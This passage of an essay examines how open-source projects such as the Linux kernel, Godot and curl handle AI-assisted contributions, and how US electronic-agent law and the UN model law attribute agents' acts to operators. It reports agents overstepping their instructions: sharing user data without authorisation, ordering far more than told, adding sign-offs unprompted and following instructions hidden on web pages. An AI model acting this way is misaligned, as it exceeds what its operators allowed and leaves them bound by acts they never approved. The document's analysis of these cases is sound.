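Jeff Layton proposed removing the tag, arguing that many people did not use it, that it advertised AI companies, and that nobody had explained why the kernel wanted the information. Pinchart (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation* replied that another kernel document on generated content still asked contributors to disclose their tools, and that the AI rules should at least mention this.

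Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, gave the explanation Layton had asked for. He wanted to know when someone had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly, and anyone who lied about it would be to blame for the lie. Pinchart used the information in the same way, and also to decide which patches to look at first, but did not need it in a tag. Layton suggested that contributors could use the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, to explain how they had used a model. Lorenzo Stoakes preferred a standard tag because a maintainer can see it immediately and search for it, unlike "vague paragraphs".

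In the same thread, Burkov (2026) asked how much AI help should count and listed seven levels, from having a model write a patch from a single prompt to learning something from the AI summary above a Google search. Burkov used the tag only for the first level and the second, in which a person had "carefully reviewed every line". So even a conscientious contributor gave the same tag to a patch that perhaps nobody had read and to one that somebody had checked thoroughly.

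The tag was also hard to enforce. In a related thread, Vlastimil Babka pointed out that a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise, so the tag penalises honest people. Babka wanted maintainers to be free to give apparent AI slop the lowest priority without fear of seeming irresponsible. Stoakes (2026), in *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* agreed. Stoakes had ignored such patches before, and found it exhausting when others second-guessed the decision.

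Brauner's shorter tag went into the documentation that summer. When Corbet circulated the change, he noted that at least one maintainer was already removing the tags from patches before applying them.

Attendees at the October 2026 Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed to drop the requirement. In the development of Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test release, 1,884 of 18,533 commits (changes recorded in the project's history, excluding those that only merge other changes) carried the tag, or about 10%. Levin cited the 10% figure in proposing the removal. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors now used language models.

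These numbers measure different things, since a contributor who uses a model may not use it for every patch. Airlie's number was also a guess. But developers broadly agreed that AI use was far more common than the tags suggested. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others did not disclose their AI use because they feared a backlash. Corbet told the summit that the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it. Shuah Khan found the tag useful, while Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead.

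When Levin posted the patch to remove it, Pinchart objected that the kernel should set clear expectations even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that Pinchart should then give up compilers and write in assembly language. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) quotes Torvalds as refusing to make "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'". He held that developers must understand their code, whatever tools they use.

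Pinchart, though, had asked for disclosure, not a ban. Torvalds had made a better argument in January, when he said that documentation would never fix AI slop because the people who send it do not label it. Kroah-Hartman could learn something from the tag on patches from honest contributors, but nothing from its absence. By October, Kroah-Hartman too supported removing the tag.

The change was still a proposal on 16 October. Ten days later, Antipov (2026) reported on the Russian site SecurityLab, in *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат*, that the requirement was gone from the documentation and the kernel's patch-checking script. The article links to the commit in Torvalds's copy of the source code, so the removal appears to have been merged.

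The ban on sign-offs by agents and the four human duties remain. If a model wrote a significant part of a patch, the rules now recommend using the cover letter to explain which tools the contributor used, what they did and how a person checked the result. Maintainers would learn much more from a few honest sentences than they did from "Assisted-by: LLM", including whether anyone had read the code. However, the cover letter is not part of the commit, so a developer who wants to know in ten years how someone made a patch may have to search old email, as the kernel's developers did when SCO sued.

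## How other projects and GitHub control who may contribute

The kernel will consider a patch from anyone willing to sign for it. Many other projects restrict who may submit work and how they may produce it, sometimes in addition to using the DCO. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them, about 12%. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, bringing the total to 281. Most such rules are very new. Of the 92 separate AI policy files the researchers tracked in a wider set of 10,000 repositories, 84 date from 2026.

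### The rules projects have chosen

Total bans are fairly uncommon. Of the 281 policies, 42 (14.9%) forbid AI in code and 15 forbid it in every kind of contribution. A ban spares maintainers from judging how carefully someone used a model, but it also excludes AI users who read and test everything they send.

Other projects accept AI-assisted work but ban agents from acting alone. Hora and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents "remain largely forbidden", although they count only 26 explicit bans. That still seems about right, because 189 policies require human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the work, and an unsupervised agent breaks those rules too.

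The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts open-source cloud software, refuses autonomous submissions "with no identifiable accountable human" because nobody would be there to maintain the work or follow up on problems. It makes an exception for well-documented automated processes, such as translation updates, if a person or team takes responsibility for managing them, even if nobody has checked the work line by line.

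Matplotlib also requires contributors to understand and explain their changes, which the DCO does not. Maintainers of Vitest, a software testing tool, label a suspicious pull request "maybe automated" and close it after three days unless a real person responds. An agent can write a convincing response, which may be why 78 policies forbid AI-written comments and discussion, including some from projects that welcome AI-written code.

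The maintainers of Mypy, which checks Python code for errors, close new contributors' pull requests if they are mostly AI-generated. Kilo Code, a coding agent, has a general limit of three open pull requests per person.

Vouching goes further by requiring a stranger to get an existing member's approval before contributing. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a vouching tool called Vouch in February 2026. It keeps a list of approved contributors and can close pull requests from everyone else. Ghostty also has a public list of people it has denounced for bad AI contributions, which other projects may use. Being on that list could hurt someone with a reputation to protect, but an anonymous operator can open a new account. Vouching is harder to get around because no one has vouched for the new account.

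### Godot's stricter policy

Godot is a free game engine whose maintainers were short of qualified reviewers long before AI agents arrived. PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* quotes February 2026 posts by Rémi Verschelde, one of the main maintainers, who called AI slop "increasingly draining and demoralizing". Maintainers were second-guessing every pull request from a new contributor, several times a day. The news aggregator Particle News put the backlog at about 4,681 open pull requests.

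The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), published on 30 June, says that AI has made pull requests easier to produce but no easier to review. It adds that AI has removed part of the reward for reviewing, because a model doesn't learn from feedback that might have helped a beginner become a maintainer.

Godot already had rules about AI. According to Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines*, it discouraged AI use, prohibited contributions made entirely by AI and required disclosure. The Foundation announced a stricter version:

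- Contributors may not use autonomous agents or "vibe coding", which means letting a model write code with little human attention. This already led to an automatic ban.
- They may not use AI to generate substantial pieces of code. It is acceptable for menial jobs such as code completion, but they must disclose any use in writing code.
- They may not use AI-generated text when communicating with people, except to translate something a person wrote.
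- A human must review and approve every pull request before it is merged.

Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests also needs explicit permission to propose a new feature or a significant restructuring of the code. They can still fix bugs and improve the documentation.

By August, Godot had defined "substantial". Its test, quoted by Hora and colleagues, considers the amount and complexity of the code, the risk of merging it and the contributor's experience. Godot presumes that anything under 15 lines is trivial. MJ Rathbun's nine replacements in matplotlib would probably have counted as trivial, but the rule against autonomous agents would still have excluded them.

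Nobody appears to have published figures on whether the policy has reduced AI submissions or the backlog. The best available figure is from June, before the policy, when the gaming news site Outlook Respawn reported that 47 of about 3,700 pull requests merged over two release cycles had disclosed AI use, and some of those were Verschelde's own experiments. That count excludes rejected pull requests and undisclosed AI use. Verschelde also said that maintainers "mechanically trust it less" when a contributor discloses AI use, which gives contributors the same reason not to disclose it as the kernel's tag did.

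Godot's ban was still in force in November, when CriticalPixel's *Godot Adds AI Sponsor Manus, Rules Still Ban AI Code* (2026) reported that the project had accepted sponsorship from an AI agent company. In December GameMaker, another game engine, copied the rules, according to Indie Tooling's *GameMaker adopts Godot's rules for AI contributions* (2026).

### Ready-made policies and the ban on disclosure

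Projects that don't want to write their own rules can copy them from a website called AI Contribution Policies. Its home page, *Your project, your rules*, offers four templates. One, "AI Allowed", permits AI-generated code, AI-written text and submissions by agents if they follow the project's usual guidelines. Unless those guidelines include something like the DCO, no person has to promise anything. Another, "AI Disallowed", is a total ban. A third, "Human Voice", allows AI-generated code, but contributors must understand it and write their own messages.

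The fourth template, *Human Responsible* (2026), is stricter than its name suggests. Contributors can use any tools they like in private, but a person must write and post each submission. Anyone who opens a pull request affirms that they wrote it, tested it and understand every part, and that they will answer reviewers in their own words. This attestation covers much more than a sign-off does. But contributors make it just by submitting, so an agent can nominally make it without its operator ever seeing the text. It is also unclear whether someone who carefully checked a function drafted by a model can honestly affirm "You wrote it yourself."

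This template also forbids notes about AI tools, and a project that adopts it may automatically close a submission that includes one. The stated reason is that disclosure "does not make an unacceptable contribution acceptable". That is true, but *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), which covers AI rules in 67 projects, found that disclosure requirements were mainly meant to help reviewers decide how closely to examine a submission.

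A contributor may therefore have to disclose AI use to one project and hide it from the next. Projects also disagree in the instruction files they write for coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that among repositories whose files have rules about commit messages (about 1,700, judging by its percentages), 3.5% require agents to credit the AI and 7.4% prohibit it. For pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% prohibit it.

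### What GitHub can tell a maintainer

GitHub's terms of service make a person responsible for an automated account. Only a human may create an account. A human may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks by accepting the terms on its behalf and giving a valid email address. Several people can direct the account, but its owner is ultimately responsible for what it does. Under these terms, someone was answerable to GitHub for MJ Rathbun from the start. However, maintainers can't learn who that person is from the terms, and GitHub may not be able to identify them from a valid email address.

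GitHub's own coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, leaves a better record of who was involved. Someone with write access to a repository assigns it a task, and it opens a draft pull request. GitHub lists the agent as the author of its commits and the person who assigned the task as co-author. If the project requires approvals, that person's approval doesn't count, so somebody else has to review the work. But these safeguards cover only GitHub's agent. A programmer can run a different agent under their own login, and its pull requests will look as if the programmer had written them.

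Signed commits don't solve this problem, because an agent with access to a contributor's key can sign them too. To sign a commit in Git, the system that records changes, a contributor uses a private key, a secret file that produces a signature only that key could have made. GitHub checks the signature against a public key on the contributor's account and shows a "Verified" badge if they match. The badge proves that someone or something with access to the private key signed exactly that commit, but not that a person wrote or read the code. Unlike the DCO's sign-off, a cryptographic signature also includes no promise that the contributor has the right to submit the code.

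In early 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers turn off pull requests altogether or limit them to collaborators, the people a project has already given special access, Particle News reported. PocketBase, a database program, accepts pull requests only from existing collaborators because of what it calls "LLM spam". Anyone else with a fix can open an issue and link to their own copy of the code. These settings block agents that ignore written rules, but they also block careful outside contributors.

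### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, changed the incentives instead. In January 2026 they ended their six-year bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller et al., 2026) reports that about one submission in six had once been valid. AI-generated reports lowered this to one in 20 or 30.

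A bounty works well when finding a plausible flaw takes effort. With a model, someone could produce many reports in an afternoon and needed only one to pay off, while volunteers had to investigate all of them. Removing the bounty gives people less reason to submit speculative reports, and they can still report real flaws. But serious researchers also lose their payment, and the change doesn't deter people who contribute to improve their résumés. Several practitioners in Afroz and colleagues' study thought résumé-building was a major reason for low-quality pull requests.

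### What happens to agent-made pull requests

Few contributors disclose AI use, even when projects ask them to. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined 19 scientific projects. The eight mainstream Python projects all ask for disclosure, and the median share of their 2026 pull requests that included it was 4.56%. Among the 11 quantum computing projects, only three of which ask, the median was 0.43%. One person can distort such figures. In one project, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 30% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026. That measures projects rather than pull requests, but it suggests that much AI use goes unreported.

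*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-made pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for human-written ones. However, a recorded review often involves no human. Review by agents alone is partly a general change in how projects work, not limited to agent-made contributions. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that agents alone reviewed 52.93% of reviewed human-written pull requests, nearly as large a share as for agent-made ones.

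Projects merge agents' work less often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two comparisons that found this, one within the same popular repositories and one between Claude Code pull requests and human-written ones submitted by the same people. According to *VeeReview* (2026), a study of agent-proposed fixes from AIDev, a collection of 932,791 agent-made pull requests, found that projects had rejected 46.41% of the fixes. The reasons for rejection are often hard to find. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an inspection of 717 closed agent-made pull requests in which 33% of the rejections had no visible explanation.

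*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's characteristics were the most important factor in whether a pull request was merged, for both agents and people. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who said they cared more about how a newcomer took part in the current review than about the newcomer's profile. Both could be true, since reviewers may rely on reputation when they are too busy to find out how someone responds.

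Some evidence suggests that AI policies change behaviour. Chen and colleagues studied 385 of them and, according to Hora and colleagues' summary, found that adopting one was associated with more disclosure and richer discussion during review. Projects that write policies may already be paying closer attention to AI, so the policies may not have caused all of this. More disclosure also doesn't mean fewer unsupervised agents. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) proposes testing the policies directly by sending autonomous agents to repositories with rules of varying strictness and measuring how the agents behave, but this was still future work in June 2026.

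### Can a site legally keep agents out?

The closest legal test so far is Amazon v. Perplexity, the marketplace lawsuit mentioned earlier. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. It found that Perplexity's shopping agent may have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, even though users had authorised the agent. Patel (2026), in *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction*, sums up the result as "the merchant's prohibition wins". Amazon also complained that the agent did not identify itself, which made it hard to tell from a human customer.

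Patel's summary is too strong for a ruling at this stage. A preliminary injunction reflects the court's view, before a trial, of who will probably win. An appeal is pending, and the appeals court may reject the reasoning.

Even if it does, a maintainer would have a weaker case than Amazon, which owns its site and objected directly to a company it could name. A maintainer doesn't own GitHub, and GitHub allows machine accounts, so an agent that ignores a project's guidelines may still be using GitHub with permission. GitHub itself would have a better claim against an operator who kept returning after a suspension, but either GitHub or the maintainer would first have to find the operator.

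### Honest newcomers and trusted accounts

One objection to these restrictions is that they hurt beginners. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research from 2016 in which casual contributors made up 48.98% of the contributors to popular projects but only 1.73% of the commits. A project that turns them away loses little code now but may lose future maintainers. The paper also cites a study in which about 30% of surveyed contributors whose pull requests had failed said the experience discouraged them.

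But newcomers were already having less success before most of the rules existed. Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and found that in 2025 the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than earlier trends predicted. Nearly all the dedicated policy files came later. Some of the fall must reflect bad submissions, but a good first patch is also easier to miss among many poor ones, so leaving everything open hurts beginners too. Godot's compromise seems better than closing pull requests to strangers, because a beginner can still earn trust with small fixes.

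The other objection is that attackers can use accounts that projects already trust. In 2026, Willison passed on a warning about a campaign to take over the accounts of prominent Rust developers and publish malware. Attackers can also earn trust themselves. In the XZ Utils case, discovered in 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years becoming a maintainer of a compression tool before adding a backdoor. Agents could make this easier, and one practitioner quoted by Afroz and colleagues thought people were already building realistic GitHub profiles for such attacks.

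This objection is correct, but limits on newcomers mainly save reviewers' time, and they can do that without stopping a determined attacker. Projects need other protection against misuse of trusted accounts. Godot requires a human to approve every pull request, including those from established contributors, which helps if the reviewer is not the author. It would not help if an attacker stole the credentials for publishing releases, because they could then skip the pull request.

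## Electronic-agent law in the United States and the UN model law

A maintainer can refuse an agent's patch, but most online shops accept any order with a valid payment. If an agent placed the order and no person checked it, a court may have to decide whether the operator has made a contract. American legislators settled much of this question around 2000, with programs in mind that mostly reordered stock. Their rules work fairly well for purchases but are much harder to apply to a sign-off on a patch.

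### The American statutes

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to adopt. The law firm Proskauer reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. States can make small changes, but the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is almost identical to the model's section on automated transactions.

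UETA's basic rule is that a contract or signature is not invalid merely because it is electronic. Four of its sections matter most for AI agents.

- Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool that can start an action, or respond to what the other side sends or does, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". An unsupervised AI agent fits this easily.
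- Section 9 deals with attribution. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the other side can prove this in any manner.
- Section 10 covers changes and errors in messages between the parties, and sometimes lets one of them cancel.
- Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent and an individual can also form one.

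Section 9 does not mention machines, but the drafters explained in their official comments that a person's actions include those of an electronic agent, because the agent is that person's tool. In the preface they went further and wrote that the actions of such machines "will bind the user of the machine". But the preface also leaves attribution to existing law, so UETA does not itself guarantee that everything an agent does will bind its operator.

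The drafters were thinking of programs that could act only within their "preset programming". They foresaw that AI might one day produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly, but did not suggest how.

Proskauer points out another gap. According to the comments, the intention behind an automated contract comes from how people program and use the machine, as though the same person did both. Today one company may train the model and another may build the agent, while the operator only types a request. If the developer builds a shopping agent to favour its own commercial partners, the programming and the use reflect different intentions.

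The federal E-SIGN Act, which covers interstate and foreign commerce, defines an electronic agent similarly. It requires that the agent's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but Congress did not define this requirement. According to a newsletter by the AI company TinyFish, the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill treated attribution as a matter for existing common law.

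Courts therefore have to decide which actions a single instruction authorises. TinyFish describes an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website. The agent also agreed, without authorisation, to share the user's data for personalised advertising, because it had concluded that this step was required.

In states that have adopted UETA, it generally takes precedence over E-SIGN. E-SIGN's condition probably matters most in New York, whose electronic signature statute has no express provision for electronic agents. Proskauer thinks a New York court might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA's comments for guidance.

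### An agent told to buy 10 units buys 1,000

Suppose the owner of a small design studio tells an agent to buy 10 keyboards from a wholesaler's website. The agent orders 1,000. The wholesaler's system accepts the order within seconds, and nobody notices the mistake until the keyboards arrive.

UETA applies because this is a business deal and both sides' conduct shows that they agreed to make it electronically. Section 14 allows a contract to form even though no person on either side looked at the order, and section 9 makes the order the owner's act. The official comments describe a closely similar case, in which a person programs a computer to order goods in response to inventory data and the computer sends a purchase order in that person's name. Unless an exception applies, the owner has agreed to buy 1,000 keyboards.

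Section 10 might provide a way out, depending on what the two businesses had agreed and who made the error.

They may have agreed on a security procedure, which can be as simple as a call to confirm an unusual order. Suppose the wholesaler had promised to hold any order above 50 units until the owner confirmed it. If the wholesaler skipped this check, and the check would have caught the error, the owner can cancel. But the owner's side must also have followed the procedure. If the owner had promised to review large orders first and the agent sent this one without that review, the owner can't use this exception.

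A different exception protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Had the owner personally typed 1,000 into the wholesaler's automated website, and had the site offered no confirmation screen or other chance to correct it, the owner could cancel. They would have to notify the wholesaler promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the keyboards, and not have used or benefited from them. (If the order had been for 1,000 downloadable reports, cancelling might be impossible, because access to information is already a benefit.)

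This exception does not cover the example, because the owner correctly typed 10 and the agent got it wrong. The official comments treat an electronic agent's mistake as a system error and leave it to the security-procedure rule or the general law of mistake.

Two commentaries interpret the exception more generously. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that people may undo purchases made by a shopping agent that gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. Stern and Greenwood take a similar view in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* and warn companies that they cannot remove this right in their terms of service.

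Section 10 requires an "error made by the individual", which counts against their reading. Their reading works best when a company runs the shopping agent for its customers, because a customer who mistypes an instruction is then arguably dealing with another person's electronic agent. But someone who typed the right number has made no error, and it is unclear why a mistake in dealing with the agent's provider should cancel a contract with the wholesaler. Their practical advice is still good. If the agent had shown the owner the order before placing it, the owner would probably have noticed the extra 990 keyboards.

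That leaves the law of mistake, for which Stern and Greenwood summarise the usual American test from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The owner must have been mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal, the mistake must have materially hurt them, and they must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the wholesaler knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

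An order history would help the owner. If the studio has eight employees and has never bought more than 12 keyboards at once, the wholesaler had reason to suspect an error. It had no such reason if the studio is a new customer and the wholesaler ships orders of 1,000 keyboards every day.

The question of risk may be harder for the owner. A court could decide that someone who gives an agent a payment card and no spending limit has accepted the risk that it will buy too much. Stern and Greenwood ask whether agents are now so well known for ignoring instructions that customers take this risk just by using one. The argument that they do will get stronger as such errors become more familiar.

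An owner who has to pay may try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. Proskauer found that the terms for early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms. In another part of their series, Stern and Greenwood suggest that a company running a shopping agent might be its customer's agent in the legal sense. The company would then have a duty to act in the customer's interests, which would give the owner a stronger claim.

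### Whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts

The law of mistake depends partly on what the wholesaler knew, but in this example the wholesaler's system accepted the order by itself. Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault in Quoine's systems, the program sold cryptocurrency to other customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price.

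Programs had made the trades on both sides, so no person had been thinking about the price at the time. The majority of the court looked instead at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended when writing the program. The programmer had included the extreme price as a fallback for when the program lacked enough market data, not to trap people making mistakes. The court held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had been wrong to reverse the trades. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have immediately seen a fundamental mistake.

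The majority's approach would be bad for the studio owner. Whoever set up the wholesaler's website probably knew nothing about the studio, so a court would find no guilty knowledge, even if the wholesaler's own records made the order look absurd. The owner would do better under Mance's approach. An American court would not have to follow either approach, and the American test is easier to meet in one respect, because it is enough that the wholesaler had "reason to know".

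TinyFish notes that the Singapore court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The programmer's knowledge is a reasonable substitute for the program's when the program does only what the programmer specified, but a poor one when the seller is also using an AI agent. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reads the studio's order history, writes in its log that the order is probably a mistake, and accepts it anyway. The programmer didn't know about the mistake and no employee read the log, but it would be odd to conclude that the wholesaler had no reason to know.

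### An agent signs its operator's name

The overnight bug fix is a harder case if the project requires a DCO sign-off. Suppose the agent reads the project's contribution guide, finds the programmer's name and email address in the computer's settings, and adds a "Signed-off-by" line to its patch, although the programmer never mentioned sign-offs. Months later, a company claims that the patch contains its code, and the project wants to hold the programmer to the certificate.

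The line's form does not prevent it from being an electronic signature under UETA, since a name typed in an email can be one. But a person must also have "executed or adopted" it "with the intent to sign the record", and the drafters called this intention the critical element. For example, they said that using a private cryptographic key only to gain access to a system is not signing. For the same reason, GitHub's "Verified" badge may not indicate a legal signature if a tool applied the key by default.

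Whether there was intent depends on what the programmer did.

- If the programmer told the agent to sign off every patch, the line is probably the programmer's signature, even on patches they never read. This resembles the drafters' example of the computer that sends purchase orders, where they considered the signature on each order attributable to the person.
- If the programmer told the agent to follow each project's rules, a court could go either way. The rules required a sign-off, but the programmer may not have read them.
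- If the programmer noticed the sign-off the next morning and left it there, they may have adopted it. The law of agency has a similar doctrine called ratification, by which someone takes on an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards.
- If the programmer gave no relevant instruction and never found out, it is hard to see any intent to sign.

The project could argue that the programmer showed enough intent by using an agent on projects that require sign-offs, since UETA's drafters said that the intention behind an automated contract comes from how people program and use the machine. This stretches the drafters' comment, which is about forming contracts. A programmer who tells an agent to fix bugs may not intend to certify anything, whereas someone who tells a machine to buy keyboards does intend to buy something.

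UETA also might not apply, because it covers only transactions, meaning dealings between two or more persons relating to "business, commercial, or governmental affairs". An employee's patch to a project that their company relies on probably fits this definition. A hobbyist's fix to a volunteer project may not, although the drafters wanted courts to interpret business and commerce broadly.

UETA also does not cover unilateral acts, such as making a will. A certificate is better seen as part of a dealing between the contributor and the maintainers, because the project requires it before taking the code. It still looks somewhat unilateral, since the contributor makes it without negotiating.

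The requirement that both sides agree to deal electronically is a smaller problem. Courts can infer agreement from conduct, and a project that takes patches by email or through GitHub has plainly agreed, as has a programmer who set an agent to submit them. But this agreement covers only the medium. A project whose rules forbid agents to sign off has not agreed to treat an agent's sign-off as valid, and section 9 requires a court to consider the context when it decides what effect a signature has.

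If UETA does not apply, the sign-off could still have some effect under the common law, but the project would again have to show that the programmer meant to sign.

An unprompted sign-off is therefore probably not the programmer's signature. The patch may still be the programmer's act, because section 9 allows a court to attribute a record to someone who never signed it. In that case the programmer has submitted the code without certifying where it came from, although the patch appears to carry a certificate.

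The Linux kernel's rule is that agents must not add sign-offs, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. This seems too strong as a description of American law, which requires a person to intend the signature but allows a machine to apply it. Someone who sets an agent to sign everything may be legally responsible for certificates they have never seen.

For a software project, though, the kernel's rule is better than the legal test, because the legal answer depends on what the programmer told the agent, which a maintainer cannot see.

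### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model statutes for countries. It adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all countries that December. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with an official guide. The model law uses the term "automated system" and expressly includes non-deterministic systems, so it doesn't have to be read broadly to cover AI agents.

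The model law's attribution rule, article 7, is more direct than anything in the text of UETA. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, they must follow it. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if that person did not know what the system was doing. To identify the person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited and what is usual in the trade. For the keyboards, the person is almost certainly the studio owner and not the company that hosts the agent.

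The owner cannot avoid attribution just because the order was unexpected. But the guide separates attribution from its legal consequences. Even if the order counts as the owner's act, other rules may excuse the owner from paying.

One such rule is article 8, which countries can include or leave out. It prevents the wholesaler from relying on the order if two conditions hold:

1. the owner could not reasonably have expected the agent's action;
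2. the wholesaler knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it.

The drafters made article 8 optional because they assumed that existing law could handle unexpected outputs, and a special rule might interfere with it. Article 8 would give the studio owner a reasonable chance of avoiding the order. If the wholesaler knew that the studio was tiny, an order for 1,000 keyboards should have made it suspicious.

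It is less certain whether the owner could have expected the error. Few people would expect an agent to multiply an order by 100, but the more often such errors happen, the easier it is to argue that every operator should expect them. The guide directs courts to consider the particular action and its circumstances, so general awareness that agents make mistakes shouldn't by itself defeat the owner's claim.

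The drafters also considered a rule about state of mind, which could have helped with the problem in *Quoine*. One suggestion was to infer a person's intentions and knowledge from the system's design and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. The drafters eventually left the question to judges because countries' existing rules varied too much.

The model law would do little to resolve the sign-off case. It applies to forming and performing contracts and leaves electronic signatures to other laws. A court would still have to decide whether the programmer intended to sign.

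A model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, and it is uncertain whether any country had enacted this one by December 2026. By 2024, more than 90 countries had based legislation on UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, so the newer one could eventually spread widely too.

Businesses can agree in advance on how to attribute their agents' actions, without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL, provides standard terms for automated contracting. The May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved. Such terms could suit companies that trade with each other regularly, but they would be less useful to a maintainer who receives a patch from a stranger.

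### How strictly to bind operators

Lawyers disagreed about strict attribution before UETA was finished. TinyFish describes a 1999 memorandum to UETA's drafters in which a working group proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as its user's acts, but giving the user defences including lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final statute has no such list, although a person can still try to prove fraud or forgery, or rely on the law of mistake.

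The case for a hijacking defence is strong. If a thief uses the studio's password to order keyboards, the order is not the owner's act, and UETA's drafters recognised that a seller might face a claim that a hacker intervened. It is a harder case when a stranger hides instructions on a web page and the owner's own agent follows them, because the owner chose to let the agent read web pages but not to obey the stranger.

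A defence for unpredictable operation would be much too broad for AI agents, since almost everything they do is somewhat unpredictable. Operators could keep the good purchases and disown the bad ones, leaving sellers to pay for a risk the operators chose to take.

According to TinyFish, the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin take nearly the opposite position. They argue that contract law judges people by what they outwardly express rather than by their private intentions, so someone who deploys an agent to make contracts cannot escape those contracts by claiming not to know what the agent did.

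This position discourages unsupervised deployment. An operator who never checks what their agent is doing can easily claim ignorance, so accepting that excuse would reward them for not checking. An operator who knows that every order will bind them has a reason to set a spending limit or ask to approve large purchases.

Strict attribution could reward a seller who notices an obvious error and keeps quiet. An objective standard can avoid that result by also taking into account what a reasonable seller would have understood. A reasonable seller would not think that an eight-person studio wanted 1,000 keyboards.

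*Spirits in the Material World* (Kerr, 1999) examined the attribution rules in the proposed UETA and recommended an approach based on agency law. Baker McKenzie explains that apparent authority, a doctrine of agency law, depends on whether the principal's words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission. If the owner had told the wholesaler that the studio's agent could order up to 50 units, the owner would not be bound by an order for 1,000. If the owner had given the agent full use of a business account and told the wholesaler nothing, the owner would probably be bound. American law does not treat software as an agent in this sense, but a court could apply the same test.

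Apparent authority and the UN's article 8 both depend on what the seller could tell at the time. This seems to be the best of these approaches because an honest seller can rely on an order that looks normal and the operator has to pay for an agent's ordinary mistakes, but nobody can profit from an order that is plainly wrong.

TinyFish mentions another view, that tort law may suit highly uncertain bargaining by agents better than contract law does. Under tort law, a court might make the studio owner pay for shipping and restocking the keyboards instead of buying all 1,000. This would be easier on operators, but sellers would be less sure whether an automated order was final.

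### Finding the person whose act it was

These rules are useful only to someone who can find the operator. The wholesaler has a delivery address and a payment record, but a maintainer who receives a patch may have only an account name. Under section 9 of UETA, the maintainer could use any evidence, including passwords, cryptographic keys and past dealings, to connect the patch with a person, but would have to obtain it first.

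UETA's drafters recognised the difficulty with anonymous clicks on a website, where they expected proof to be the main issue. They also accepted that there may be no legal relationship if a visitor gives no identification and agrees to nothing.

In the matplotlib incident, a court might have treated MJ Rathbun's pull request as its operator's act, but that would not have told Scott Shambaugh who the operator was. UNCITRAL's drafters considered requiring people to disclose information about their automated systems, such as who had deployed them, but decided against it. Article 9 of the model law only preserves any disclosure duties that a country's other laws impose.

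## Who pays when an agent causes harm

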